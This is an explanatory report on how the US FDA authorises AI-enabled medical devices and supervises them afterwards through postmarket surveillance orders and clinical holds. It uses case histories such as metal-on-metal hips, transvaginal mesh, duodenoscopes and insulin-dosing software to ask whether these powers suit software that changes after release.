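# FDA surveillance orders and clinical holds as a precedent for monitoring AI systems that change after release

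## How medical devices reach the US market and what the FDA can do afterwards

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. It can order a maker to study a device already on the market, and it can halt a clinical trial of a device that puts subjects at unreasonable risk. After artificial intelligence software is released, makers retrain it, some programs can learn in use, and the patients or users change. How well do the FDA's two powers serve as a model for supervising such software?

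As the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged while people use it. This assumption underlies the whole system of device regulation. It is roughly right for a steel hip joint but less obviously right for software, which a maker can alter far more easily.

### Risk classes and routes to market

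Under US law, a medical device is almost any article, other than a drug, that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and this can include software. Congress created the present system in 1976, with stricter controls for riskier devices. The FDA has since sorted about 1,700 generic types of device into three classes, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*.

Class I holds the products with the least potential for harm, such as elastic bandages. Their makers must follow the FDA's general controls, which require them to register their factories, list their products, meet manufacturing and labelling rules, and report adverse events. Most class I devices need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices and adds special controls, which the FDA usually writes for one type of device. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* gives performance standards, patient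 registries and special labelling as examples. Class III covers implants, life-sustaining devices and other products with the highest risk. Most AI devices so far are in class II.

The class largely settles the route to market, and the three main routes ask for quite different evidence.

Most class II devices reach the market through a 510(k), named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA calls authorization by this route "clearance". The maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on sale. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* lists the points of comparison as intended use, technological characteristics and, where needed, performance testing. Some 510(k) submissions must include clinical evidence, but many rely on laboratory and software tests instead.

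A device of a type that nobody sold before 1976 falls into class III automatically, even if it poses little risk. If it has no predicate, its maker can file a De Novo request asking the FDA to place it in class I or II instead. The maker must show that general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Some requests also need clinical evidence.

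Premarket approval (PMA) is the most demanding route and applies to class III devices. The maker cannot rely on a device's resemblance to an earlier product and must show that the device itself is safe and effective, using valid scientific evidence that includes clinical data.

The 510(k)'s comparative standard has a known weakness, which Price (2026) describes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*. If device B is equivalent to device A, and C to B, C is not necessarily equivalent to A. Lawyers and researchers call this problem predicate creep. In one case Price cites, a program that looked for abnormal breast tissue on magnetic resonance images served as the predicate for one that looked for abnormal brain tissue on CT scans.

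The FDA defends the route in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. The average submission now runs to more than 1,000 pages, the agency has barred 1,758 devices from further use as predicates, and fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices each year undergo one of the two more serious grades of recall. The low recall rate is reassuring about faults that people noticed, but it is weaker evidence about software that misses a few more tumours in one hospital than in another, because such an error can easily pass without anyone tracing it to the device.

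There is little clinical evidence on how AI devices affect patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. The other devices may have been tested in unregistered studies or on stored images, which the figure of 34 excludes. Even so, a hospital buying cleared software will seldom know whether patients fare better with it.

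### How many AI devices there are, and which software is not a device

The FDA authorised its first AI-enabled devices in 1995. The Congressional Research Service put the total at about 1,450 in June 2026. By September the FDA's public list had grown to 1,614, as Mesko (2026) reported in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*:

| Route to market | AI devices | Share |
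|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 | 96% |
| De Novo classification | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 1.3% |

Annual authorisations of AI devices rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the total, followed by cardiovascular medicine with 154. None of the listed devices uses generative AI, the kind that writes text or produces images. The real total is probably somewhat higher, because the FDA relies on the makers' public summaries to identify AI devices. In its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, the agency asks companies to include the relevant information in those summaries.

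Much medical software is not in this count because it is not legally a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition: programs for hospital administration, programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease, electronic patient records, and tools that only transfer, store or display certain data. It also removed some clinical decision support software, which advises health professionals about patients.

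Decision support software falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets four conditions, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It must not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as the trace of an electrocardiogram. It must work from medical information about the patient or from general medical knowledge. Its recommendations must go to a professional, so an app that advises patients directly does not qualify. And the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software. Radiology probably dominates the FDA's list partly because programs that read scans cannot use this exemption. Mesko attributes the dominance to how well deep learning suits images, which is surely also part of the reason.

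In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of these rules, as *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor a single recommendation, or a risk score for a specific disease, counted as a device. The FDA now says it will use "enforcement discretion" for some of these products, which means that it still regards them as devices but chooses not to regulate them.

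A program that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can now go on sale without review, but it needs authorisation if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. A companion guidance also exempts many wearable sensors from review, including ones that estimate blood pressure, if the maker sells them only for wellness and meets certain other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA had been too cautious about low-risk software, but warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly.

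The FDA has authority only over software that meets the definition of a device, so it cannot require a submission, demand adverse event reports, order a study or require a recall for a program that falls outside it. The agency can start regulating software it has chosen not to regulate by withdrawing its enforcement discretion. Under section 520 of the Act, in the text on govinfo, it can also return some excluded software, including decision support, to the definition if it finds that use of the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must first publish its evidence and take public comment.

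### The FDA's powers from trial to market

For software that does count as a device, what the FDA can do depends on where the product stands.

| Stage | Position of the device | Main powers of the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Investigators test it on people | Refuse or withdraw permission for the trial; impose a clinical hold |
| Authorisation | The maker has applied to sell it | Refuse; attach a post-approval study to a premarket approval |
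| Market | It is on sale | Receive adverse event reports; issue a surveillance order; oversee or order a recall; ban the device |

A maker that needs clinical evidence has to test the device on people before the FDA has authorised it, which can require permission called an investigational exemption. The sponsor, usually the maker, submits a plan, an ethics committee reviews it, and the application takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Under the regulations on eCFR, no exemption is needed for certain non-invasive tests of diagnostic devices if doctors confirm the results by another established method. This could cover many studies of image-reading software.

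The FDA can impose a clinical hold, which forbids a sponsor to start or continue a device trial. Congress wrote this power into the device law in 2012. The FDA can use it at any time, chiefly on the ground that the device poses an unreasonable risk to the subjects.

A clinical hold applies to an investigation, so it cannot stop the ordinary sale and use of a product already on the market. If a company sells a program for detecting strokes and starts a trial of the same program for detecting tumours, a hold would end the tumour trial, but hospitals could go on using the program for strokes. Lunde's count suggests that few of the AI devices now on sale went through the kind of trial a hold is meant for, though it leaves out trials of products that never reached the market.

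**Authorisation.** When the FDA approves a high-risk device, it can require the maker, as a condition of approval, to run a post-approval study once the device is on sale. This power is part of premarket approval, so it is available for only 21 of the 1,614 AI products on the September list. For class II devices, the FDA can instead include postmarket surveillance among the special controls for a device type.

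After it authorises a device, the FDA relies first on adverse event reports. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and the reports go into a public database called MAUDE. Doctors and patients may also report but have no direct legal duty to. Price notes that manufacturers file almost 97% of all reports, so the FDA learns of most problems from the company that sold the device.

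If reports or other evidence raise a question about a marketed device, the FDA can issue a surveillance order under section 522 of the Act, requiring the maker to study the question. Post-approval studies also produce data on devices in use, but the FDA imposes them as a condition of approval, whereas it can issue a surveillance order for a device it cleared years earlier through a 510(k). The agency keeps separate databases for the two, as the menu of its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows.

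A surveillance order produces evidence but leaves the device on sale, so the FDA needs other powers to get a dangerous device corrected or taken off the market. For most recalls, the company proposes a strategy, and the FDA reviews it, grades the recall by risk and checks that the recall works. The FDA can also order a recall. The statute (available on govinfo) also allows it to ban a device that presents an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury.

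### Locked models, adaptive models and drift

An AI device can change in more than one way, and the FDA's powers meet each kind of change differently.

A *locked model* keeps the same parameters, the numbers set during training, until its maker releases a new version. A locked program that marks suspected nodules on chest scans will treat the same scan the same way in March and November, unless the maker updates it in between. A 2019 FDA discussion paper described the AI software the agency had authorised by then as typically locked. A new version may need a new submission, unless the change falls within a change plan that the FDA authorised in advance.

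An *adaptive model* changes its own parameters during use, without a new release from the maker. For example, an adaptive alarm for falling blood pressure might adjust its threshold each week based on records from its ward. The same readings could then trigger the alarm one month but not the next, and two hospitals that bought the same product would eventually have alarms with different thresholds. Price reports that the FDA has not yet authorised any adaptive system.

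*Drift* is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in how those data relate to outcomes, that can alter the model's performance even if the software stays the same. When the coronavirus pandemic began in 2020, programs that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, became much less accurate because hospital patients no longer resembled those of a few months before. A locked model is as susceptible to drift as any other, and it cannot adjust until its maker updates it.

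## How postmarket surveillance orders work and what they have found

Drift could cause a sepsis program to miss more patients each month for years before anyone at the FDA noticed. Adverse event reports might alert the agency, but it cannot calculate a failure rate from them because nobody reports the cases where the program worked. The FDA can issue a surveillance order to find the rate.

Part 822 of the federal food and drug regulations, published in eCFR's *Postmarket Surveillance*, defines postmarket surveillance as the "active, systematic, scientifically valid" collection, analysis and interpretation of data about a device on the market. In practice the FDA is less strict than the word "active" suggests. Its guidance for makers, *Postmarket Surveillance Under Section 522* (2022), accepts one design in which the company, instead of looking for problems itself, only systematically gathers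 what other people choose to report.

### When the FDA can order a study

The power covers devices in classes II and III. A device qualifies if it meets any one of four criteria:

- its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences;
- the FDA expects significant use in children;
- the maker intends it to stay in the body for more than a year;
- the maker intends it to support or sustain life outside a hospital or similar facility.

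Most medical software can qualify for a surveillance order only under the criteria on failure and on children. Part 822 counts any deviation from a device's performance specifications as a failure, so software can fail without crashing or freezing. For the criterion on children, the FDA counts everyone up to the age of 21 as a child, whether or not the label mentions children.

Even when a device meets a criterion, the FDA must identify a surveillance question before issuing an order. The question might come from adverse event reports, a recall, a published study or a doubt left unresolved by the premarket review. According to the guidance, defining this question is the most important part of the FDA team's discussion. The team also considers whether the maker should answer it before authorisation, and whether another study, a label change or a recall would address it. The FDA may decide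 not to issue an order if hospital records or a registry already hold good enough data and the maker will analyse them promptly, so a low number of orders does not prove that the agency has been inactive.

The FDA can issue the order when it authorises the device or at any time afterwards. If it expects significant use in children, it can also make the study a condition of authorisation.

### From the order to the final report

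The order is a letter that names the device and gives the FDA's reason. The maker has 30 days to submit a plan, which must cover the study's objectives, endpoints, sample size, data sources and statistical tests, and name a qualified person to run it. The FDA then has 60 days to review the plan. It can approve the plan, ask for revisions or reject it, depending on whether the plan would produce useful data that answer the question.

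Surveillance must start within 15 months of the order. The FDA usually counts a study as started when the first patient enrols, or when data begin to accumulate if the study has no patients. It can require up to 36 months of prospective surveillance, in which investigators identify the subjects at the outset and follow them over time. The 36 months run from the start of surveillance.

The FDA normally needs the maker's agreement to set a longer surveillance period, and if they disagree, a dispute resolution panel takes up the matter. For devices with significant use in children, the FDA can impose a longer period on its own authority, but only if it needs the time to study how the device affects growth and development, or how growth, development or activity affects the device.

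A maker that objects to the order, or to the FDA's decision on its plan, can ask for a meeting with the responsible official, internal review, an informal hearing or review by the dispute panel. It can also request an exemption by showing that the question does not apply to its device or that it already has the answer, but it must keep complying until the FDA grants the exemption.

If a maker fails to comply with a surveillance order, the law treats its device as misbranded. The FDA can then pursue seizure of the product, an injunction, civil fines or prosecution. In practice it often begins with a warning letter. The Gray Sheet's *FDA '522' Guidance* (2016) mentions one sent to Argo Medical Technologies, later ReWalk Robotics, a maker of powered exoskeletons that had failed to put together a surveillance plan. A company that stops selling its device must still finish the study unless the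 FDA excuses the company.

The guidance calls for interim reports every six months for the first two years after the FDA approves the plan, then once a year, and a final report within three months of the last data point. If the final report raises concerns, the FDA might ask for a new label, advise doctors on how to manage patients or issue another order. Neither the regulation nor the guidance names a result that would oblige the FDA to act.

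### How a surveillance order differs from a post-approval study

Post-approval studies also follow devices in ordinary use, but because they are conditions of approval, the FDA can require them only for devices that go through premarket approval or a separate route for devices that treat rare conditions. No statute limits their length, so the FDA and the maker agree on a timetable.

Surveillance orders mostly concern devices that are not subject to post-approval studies. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found in its audit *Medical Devices* (2015) that about 94% of the surveillance orders it examined were for devices that had reached the market through the 510(k) or De Novo routes. Nearly all AI devices reached the market the same way, so a surveillance order is the FDA's main way to require a new study of them.

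The reporting requirements for the two kinds of study have become more alike. *FDA issues new draft guidances on device postmarket surveillance* (Eglovitch, 2021) describes parallel proposals to require device makers to report how many patients they had enrolled in either kind, since many of these studies fall behind on enrollment.

### A worked example: a hospital sepsis alert

A hypothetical class II program reads vital signs and laboratory results and alerts nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* includes a real sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the agency authorised in April 2024. The hypothetical program's maker retrains it every three months. Its label claims that it catches 80% of cases, but two hospitals report that it catches far fewer.

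The program meets the criterion on failure because falling below the claimed 80% is a deviation from its performance specifications, and delayed treatment of sepsis can kill. The criteria on implants and life support do not apply, since the program is not an implant and nobody uses it at home to sustain life. The criterion on children would also apply if many children's hospitals bought the program.

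The surveillance question might be what share of patients who develop sepsis the program flags, in ordinary use, before a doctor begins treatment. If the maker uses all the time the rules allow, the study runs as follows.

| Months after the order | Step | Updates to the model so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maker submits its plan | 0 |
| 3 | FDA completes its 60-day review | 1 |
| 15 | Last permitted date to start | 5 |
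| 51 | 36 months of surveillance end | 17 |
| 54 | Final report due | 18 |
| 56 | FDA completes its review of the report | 18 |

By month 51 the model has changed 17 times, five by the start of the study and 12 since. The version that the two hospitals complained about has long been out of use, and no patient in the study encountered it.

A final figure that pools all patients could hide a decline in performance. Suppose the program caught 80% of cases in the first half of the study and 60% in the second, with equal numbers of patients in each. The pooled result would be 70%.

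Analysing each version separately avoids this but leaves fewer patients per version. If the study collects 1,200 cases of sepsis and the true rate is 80%, the pooled estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points. With twelve versions and 100 cases each, the margin for each version's estimate is about 8 points, so a drop from 80% to 74% after one update would be hard to distinguish from random variation.

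The maker's submission must list all relevant model numbers and the device identifiers, which are codes for specific versions or models. The FDA would therefore know which version was on sale when the plan arrived. But Part 822 has no rule for a device that changes during the study, and it does not require separate results for each version. The maker needs written permission for any change to the plan that affects the nature or validity of the data, although a change to the product could affect the data just as much.

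The 51 months are an upper limit, however, and a sensible order could produce an answer much sooner. Sepsis develops within days, so investigators need not follow anyone for three years. The FDA recommends that studies of this kind enrol all their patients within 24 months of the order, and a study of the alert could finish soon after that, by which time the model would have changed eight times. A retrospective study of stored hospital records would be faster still, and the guidance allows one where the data are good enough. The FDA could also ask for results by version. Nothing in section 522 prevents any of this, but judging by the record, it might not happen on time.

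### How many studies makers finish

GAO counted every surveillance order from May 2008 to February 2015 and compared them with post-approval studies from roughly the same years.

| | Post-approval studies | Surveillance orders |
|---|---|---|
| Studies ordered | 313 | 392 |
| Completed | 62 (20%) | 8 (2%) |
| Ongoing and on schedule | 182 | 21 |
| Ongoing but delayed | 43 | 19 |
| Inactive | 26 (8%) | 344 (88%) |
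| Average time to completion | 36 months | 29 months |

The 2% figure needs context, partly because the FDA issues a separate order for each model. A company with many similar artificial hips might receive 20 or more orders, then get permission to combine them. GAO found that 108 orders had been combined into 13 studies. The FDA had terminated another 95 because they were no longer relevant, for example after the maker changed what the device was for, and had withdrawn 12 because makers had answered the question from public data. The largest group of inactive orders, 129, fell under "other", which included orders for devices that companies had stopped selling or were redesigning.

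The count was also early, because the FDA had issued more than three-quarters of the orders in 2011 and 2012. A study ordered then that took its full 15 months to start and 36 months to run could not have finished by February 2015. Still, the 19 delayed studies had been going for an average of 49 months, and some had not yet begun to collect data as planned.

Little had improved nine years later. In July 2024 the law firm Epstein Becker Green analysed the FDA's database and found surprisingly few completed studies. The FDA had terminated or consolidated many of the orthopaedic studies from 2011. The database had too little information on enrolment or end dates to show how large the studies were, how long they took or how often they succeeded. The firm's clients include device makers, who have their own reasons to dislike these studies, but the FDA's critics could make the same complaint about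 missing data.

The FDA has since adopted clearer status labels. In 2026, its *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* listed 22 active orders. Twelve were delayed, meaning they were behind schedules that the manufacturers had proposed and the FDA had approved. One, for a device used to remove breast implants, was noncompliant. Two orders on artificial jaw joints had been open for 15 years, since February 2011. These figures exclude closed orders, so they can't be used to calculate a completion rate, and they overrepresent slow studies, which stay open longer.

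Epstein Becker Green also concluded that surveillance orders had fallen into disuse, which may be slightly too strong. The FDA appears to number its orders in sequence within each year, and one from October 2024 is number 12. Still, a dozen orders a year is very few compared with the thousands of devices that enter the market annually.

Post-approval studies do better, but their record is still disappointing. *Does FDA Have a Postmarket Surveillance Problem?* (Crotti, 2015) reports on a Yale-led project that looked for studies of high-risk devices three to five years after approval and found few. Makers had completed only six of the 33 post-approval studies the FDA required for those devices.

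FDA officials told GAO that the studies run late because makers struggle to enrol patients. Patients who can get a device from any hospital gain little by joining a study of it, and their doctors have to do extra paperwork. Enrolment may be less of a problem for software that works from hospital records, since investigators could often use data hospitals already collect. They would still need to get hospitals to share the records and then establish which patients had the disease, which can take a lot of work.

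Completion rates do not show whether an order did any good. The three best-known groups of orders turned out very differently.

### Metal-on-metal hips

In a metal-on-metal hip implant, a metal ball moves inside a metal socket. As the surfaces wear, they shed particles that can damage the surrounding bone and tissue. U.S. surgeons had used many models that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route.

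The first strong warnings came from outside the FDA. In August 2010 DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, recalled its ASR hip worldwide after data from the joint registry for England and Wales showed that about one in eight patients with the implant had needed another operation within five years. Such a registry records every hip that surgeons implant and every one they later replace, so researchers can compare models without enrolling patients in a special study.

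The FDA responded in May 2011 by ordering the makers of metal-on-metal hips to study them. GAO counted 176 orders for orthopaedic devices that year. Epstein Becker Green noted that the FDA accepted cross-sectional designs for at least some orthopaedic studies, meaning that investigators examined patients once instead of following them over time. This was practical for patients who had received their implants years earlier, but a single examination cannot show when a problem began.

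In January 2013, 20 months after the orders, the FDA proposed requiring makers of metal-on-metal total hips to obtain premarket approval, without waiting for the study results. No study with three years of prospective follow-up could have finished by then. The FDA made the requirement final in February 2016. By the deadline that May, no metal-on-metal total hip had approval, and the makers had stopped selling them.

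Registries and research that the FDA had not ordered provided most of what surgeons learned about these hips, chiefly that many models failed sooner than other kinds. Sales had been falling since the ASR recall, and lawsuits added to the pressure on manufacturers. In November 2013, DePuy agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle thousands of claims. The FDA's orders may have hastened some withdrawals, because a company had little reason to pay for a study of a declining product. But the orders probably contributed little to the evidence, and the FDA eventually terminated many of them.

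### Transvaginal mesh

Surgeons began implanting synthetic mesh through the vagina to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which the bladder, womb or bowel drops out of place. Most of these products, too, had 510(k) clearance. Women reported severe pain, and in some the mesh wore through the vaginal wall. The FDA issued a warning in 2008 and a stronger one in July 2011, when it said serious complications were not rare. In September 2011 it asked an advisory committee to consider the problem. Partly in response to that meeting, it issued 109 surveillance orders for surgical mesh on 3 January 2012, by GAO's count.

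Most makers stopped selling prolapse mesh instead of completing studies. The orders were surely one reason, since they required expensive research on products already on sale. But by then women were also suing the makers in large numbers, eventually more than 100,000 of them, and a company might well have withdrawn its mesh because of the lawsuits alone. Johnson & Johnson already faced both the orders and the lawsuits when it announced in June 2012 that it would stop selling several mesh products. Nobody can say with confidence how many makers would have stayed without the orders.

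In January 2016 the FDA moved prolapse mesh into class III and gave the remaining makers until July 2018 to apply for premarket approval. In April 2019 it ordered the last two makers, Boston Scientific and Coloplast, to stop selling it. They had not shown that mesh worked better than surgery with the patient's own tissue, which the FDA considered necessary to justify the added risks. The FDA's authority for that order came from the premarket approval requirement, not from the surveillance orders.

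The FDA still required both companies to keep following the women already in their ordered studies, and it made the results public in 2022. Three years after surgery, women with mesh had done about as well as women without it, but some of the women with mesh had complications that only mesh can cause. The FDA saw no reason to let the products return to the market.

Here a surveillance order produced a three-year comparison with the alternative operation, which neither registries nor lawsuits had supplied. The results took ten years to arrive, and by then the products had been off the market for three years.

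### Duodenoscopes

A duodenoscope is a flexible tube that doctors pass through the mouth into the top of the small intestine, mostly to treat blocked bile ducts. US doctors use duodenoscopes in more than 500,000 procedures a year. Hospitals clean and reuse them, but the tip has a small moving part with crevices that are hard to reach. Several hospitals traced outbreaks of drug-resistant infection to duodenoscopes even though staff appeared to have followed the cleaning instructions. One of these outbreaks, in Los Angeles, became public in February 2015.

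In October 2015 the FDA ordered Olympus, Pentax and Fujifilm, the three companies that sold duodenoscopes in the United States, to find out how often the instruments stayed contaminated after cleaning and whether hospital staff could follow the cleaning instructions. For the main study, investigators had to sample cleaned instruments in working hospitals and culture the samples, so the study needed no patients.

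All three companies fell behind, and the FDA sent them warning letters in March 2018. The first interim results came out in December 2018, 38 months after the orders. They showed dangerous bacteria on up to 3% of samples from instruments that hospitals had cleaned and considered ready for the next patient. By April 2019 the figure had risen to as much as 5.4%.

In August 2019 the FDA advised hospitals to begin moving to partly or fully disposable duodenoscopes. The surveillance order changed what the FDA did more clearly here than in the other two cases. The outbreaks had shown that contamination was possible, but adverse event reports could not have shown how common it was, because most contaminated instruments do not cause an infection that anyone traces.

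Some of the changes that followed the outbreaks had causes other than the orders. Olympus recalled its main model in January 2016 to replace part of the tip, before the study had produced any results. Hospitals had tightened their cleaning on their own initiative, and a Senate investigation had put pressure on both the companies and the FDA.

Newer designs raised the same question, and the FDA issued further orders for Pentax and Olympus models in November 2019, January 2020 and April 2021. In 2026, more than six years after the first of these orders, its database listed all three studies as delayed, although hospitals were already using the new models in place of older ones. As in the sepsis case, the evidence fell behind the product, even though the product had changed only once or twice.

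### Has the FDA ever ordered a study of an AI device?

There is no clear case of the FDA ordering surveillance of a product it identifies as AI-enabled. Radiology, the field of most AI devices, is not among the specialties of the 22 active orders or among those that GAO listed for 2008 to 2015. The FDA may have issued and closed such an order between those two records, but if it did, the order attracted very little notice.

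The FDA has, however, ordered studies of software that makes treatment decisions. Four of the active orders concern programs that control insulin pumps for people with diabetes: Insulet's SmartAdjust (2022), Tandem's Control-IQ (2023), Beta Bionics' iLet Dosing Decision Software (2024) and DEKA Loop (2025). Each takes readings from a glucose sensor and adjusts the insulin dose without waiting for a doctor. The FDA probably wanted more data because too much insulin can kill within hours and many of the users are children.

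Whether these programs count as AI depends on the definition. Innolitics' *iLet® Dosing Decision Software* describes the iLet as using "adaptive control algorithms". The iLet starts from little more than the user's body weight and adjusts its dosing as readings come in. The FDA cleared it in May 2023 and again in September, but the agency's AI list has no insulin-dosing program among its entries from March 2023 to September 2025. This omission is weak evidence, because the FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive.

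The iLet also seems to conflict with Price's statement that the FDA has not authorised any adaptive system, because it changes its own settings for each person during use. Price may have meant models that retrain themselves on new data, whereas the iLet adjusts its doses according to rules that its maker has fixed. A regulator worried about software that behaves differently in month 12 than in month one would have reason to care about both kinds.

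The iLet order, which the FDA issued on 4 March 2024, is the best available example of what a surveillance order for an AI device might look like. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The iLet Experience Study*, Beta Bionics plans to follow 1,875 people with type 1 diabetes, aged six and over, for 12 months each. The company will count episodes of dangerously low blood sugar and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening result of too little insulin, and will record faults with the device. Much of the data will come from the device through an app that users must keep running, and monthly surveys will supply more.

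The study has 1,875 participants, more than four times the 440 in the iLet's main trial before clearance, so it has a better chance of catching rare harms. It has no control group. Beta Bionics will compare participants' results with published figures, with the earlier trial and, for some measures, with their own results before they had the iLet. Participants must speak and read English and agree to upload their data regularly. People who do that may manage their diabetes better than the average user, which would make the software look safer in the study than it is.

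Biotech Hunter's *The iLet Experience Study* gives a start date of 1 May 2024, well within the 15-month limit, and an expected completion date of 30 June 2027, almost 40 months after the order. The FDA already lists the study as delayed.

In August 2024, 20 months after ordering a study of SmartAdjust, the FDA extended the program's use from type 1 diabetes to adults with type 2, who differ in age, weight and insulin needs from the people it was first meant for. The iLet study excludes people with type 2 diabetes. Its public description also doesn't specify a software version, so if an update made severe low blood sugar more common, the investigators could detect it only if they had recorded which version each person was using at the time.

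## The clinical hold and the standard of unreasonable risk

A clinical hold stops a trial, whereas a surveillance order leaves a device in use. The ground for a hold is unreasonable risk to the subjects, and Congress largely left the FDA to interpret that phrase.

### Which trials need the FDA's permission

An investigational exemption lets a company ship an unauthorised device to the doctors testing it and frees the company from many registration and manufacturing rules. Its purpose under section 520(g) of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*, is to encourage useful inventions and leave investigators "optimum freedom", as far as safety and ethics allow.

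A sponsor generally has to apply to the FDA only if the study uses a significant-risk device. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980) defines this as a device with the potential for serious risk to a subject's health, safety or welfare. Examples include implants and life-support equipment, but the definition also covers devices of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease. Software that looks for strokes on brain scans could qualify, since a missed stroke can leave a patient disabled.

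Studies of lower-risk devices do not need an application to the FDA. The rules treat them as already approved if an ethics board (an institutional review board) agrees that the risk is low and approves the study, and the sponsor obtains consent, monitors the trial and keeps records. The FDA may never learn of such a study. Hong (2022) explains in *Introduction to Medical Device Law and Regulation* that the sponsor classifies the risk first, the ethics board can overrule the sponsor, and the FDA can overrule both. Hong gives breast implants and surgical lasers as examples of significant-risk devices, and infant jaundice monitors as an example of a lower-risk device.

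Whether a device poses a significant risk also depends on how the study uses it, as the CITI Program explains in its training for researchers. Stroke software probably poses a significant risk if its alert determines who goes to surgery, but it may not if a specialist still reads every scan as quickly as before.

Guidance from the FDA (2014) allows it to approve a significant-risk trial on condition that the sponsor settles minor problems within 45 days, or to approve enrolment of only a first group of patients while outstanding questions remain. The FDA can't refuse a trial merely because the results might not be good enough to support authorisation. Congress added that limit in 2012, in the same law that created the hold. The FDA can still refuse a trial that is scientifically unsound, but it is not obvious how to distinguish such a trial from one whose results merely might not support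 authorisation.

### What the FDA must find to impose a hold

Section 520(g)(8), which lets the FDA impose a clinical hold, lists what the agency must consider when judging whether a risk is unreasonable: the investigators' qualifications, the information about the device, the design of the trial, the condition under study and the subjects' health. A heart pump that causes strokes in 5% of patients might be a reasonable risk for people who would otherwise die within months, but it would not be for people with mild symptoms.

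Congress set no numerical limit on risk, and its list of factors does not mention benefit. That omission is odd because the FDA's test for refusing a trial weighs the risks against the expected benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge. The FDA presumably considers benefit when it decides whether a risk is "unreasonable". The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations for Medical Device Investigational Device* (2017) supports that reading because it includes the hold power among the controls that can make a trial's risks acceptable.

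The statute lets the FDA add other grounds for a hold by regulation. But Part 812, which governs device trials, has no section on holds, so in practice the subjects' safety is the only ground.

The FDA must state the basis for a hold, including the specific information behind it, and confirm the hold in writing. During the hold, the sponsor can't enrol anyone new, though under the 2014 guidance people already in the trial should receive monitoring and treatment. To have the hold lifted, the sponsor sends a written request with enough supporting evidence, and the FDA has 30 days to reply with reasons. A sponsor can also ask for a detailed account of why the FDA halted the trial, according to Citeline's *IDE “Clinical Holds” Can Prompt Industry Request For FDA Rationale*.

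The FDA could already stop trials before 2012, but less conveniently. It can keep a trial from starting by disapproving the application, on grounds that include excessive risk, inadequate consent forms and false statements. Under section 520(g)(5), it can also withdraw the exemption that permits a trial already under way, if the sponsor no longer meets the conditions. It must offer a hearing first, unless further testing would create an unreasonable risk to public health. A hold requires no hearing and leaves the exemption in place, so the agency can stop enrolment at once and discuss the remedy afterwards.

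The hold power, as worded, covers the sponsor of any investigation, so it seems to apply even to lower-risk studies that never needed an application. But the FDA would have to find out that something had gone wrong in such a study before it could impose a hold.

### Who else can stop a trial

The FDA is rarely the first to notice a problem in a trial. The ethics board reviews the study as it continues and can withdraw its approval. Many larger trials also have a data monitoring committee, made up of outside experts who examine the results as they accumulate and advise the sponsor whether to continue. The committee often uses stopping rules that the sponsor set in advance, such as a maximum rate of a certain complication.

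The sponsor also has a legal duty to stop. Under section 812.46 of the regulations, it must immediately evaluate any serious adverse effect that the trial plan did not predict, including a known complication that is more frequent or more severe than expected. If the sponsor concludes that the effect presents an unreasonable risk to subjects, it must end the affected part of the trial within five working days of reaching that conclusion and within 15 working days of first learning of the effect.

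So the sponsor applies much the same standard as the FDA, but with earlier access to the data and a strong financial interest in continuing. The regulations partly offset that interest by requiring a sponsor that has terminated a significant-risk trial to get approval from both the ethics board and the FDA before resuming it. Nobles Medical Technology II, which had paused its own trial of a stitch for closing a hole in the heart, received the FDA's permission to restart in October 2025 (*Nobles Gains FDA Approval to Restart NobleStitch Clinical Trial*, Cardiac Interventions Today, 2025).

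### Two halted trials

The clearest public example of a device hold is the trial of the EndoBarrier, a sleeve that lines the upper intestine to limit food absorption. Its maker, GI Dynamics, was testing it in obese people with type 2 diabetes and had planned to enrol about 500. In March 2015 the FDA halted enrolment after four of the 325 patients enrolled so far developed a liver abscess, a bacterial infection that needs immediate treatment (Thibault, 2015, *GI Dynamics Faces Yet Another Hurdle as U.S. Trial Halted*).

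Four abscesses among 325 participants is a rate of 1.2%, but that understates the risk because some participants never received the sleeve. BioCentury's *EndoBarrier* (2015) describes the trial as sham-controlled. Fierce Biotech's *FDA puts hold on pivotal GI Dynamics trial for obesity device* notes that the abscesses were a known complication but were more common than the company had expected. In a later safety notice to customers, GI Dynamics (2015) wrote that the rate had passed the trial's preset threshold of 2%.

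The FDA never lifted the hold. The company and the FDA discussed how to reduce the infections but found no feasible way. GI Dynamics (2015) announced the end of the trial on 30 July, less than five months after the hold began.

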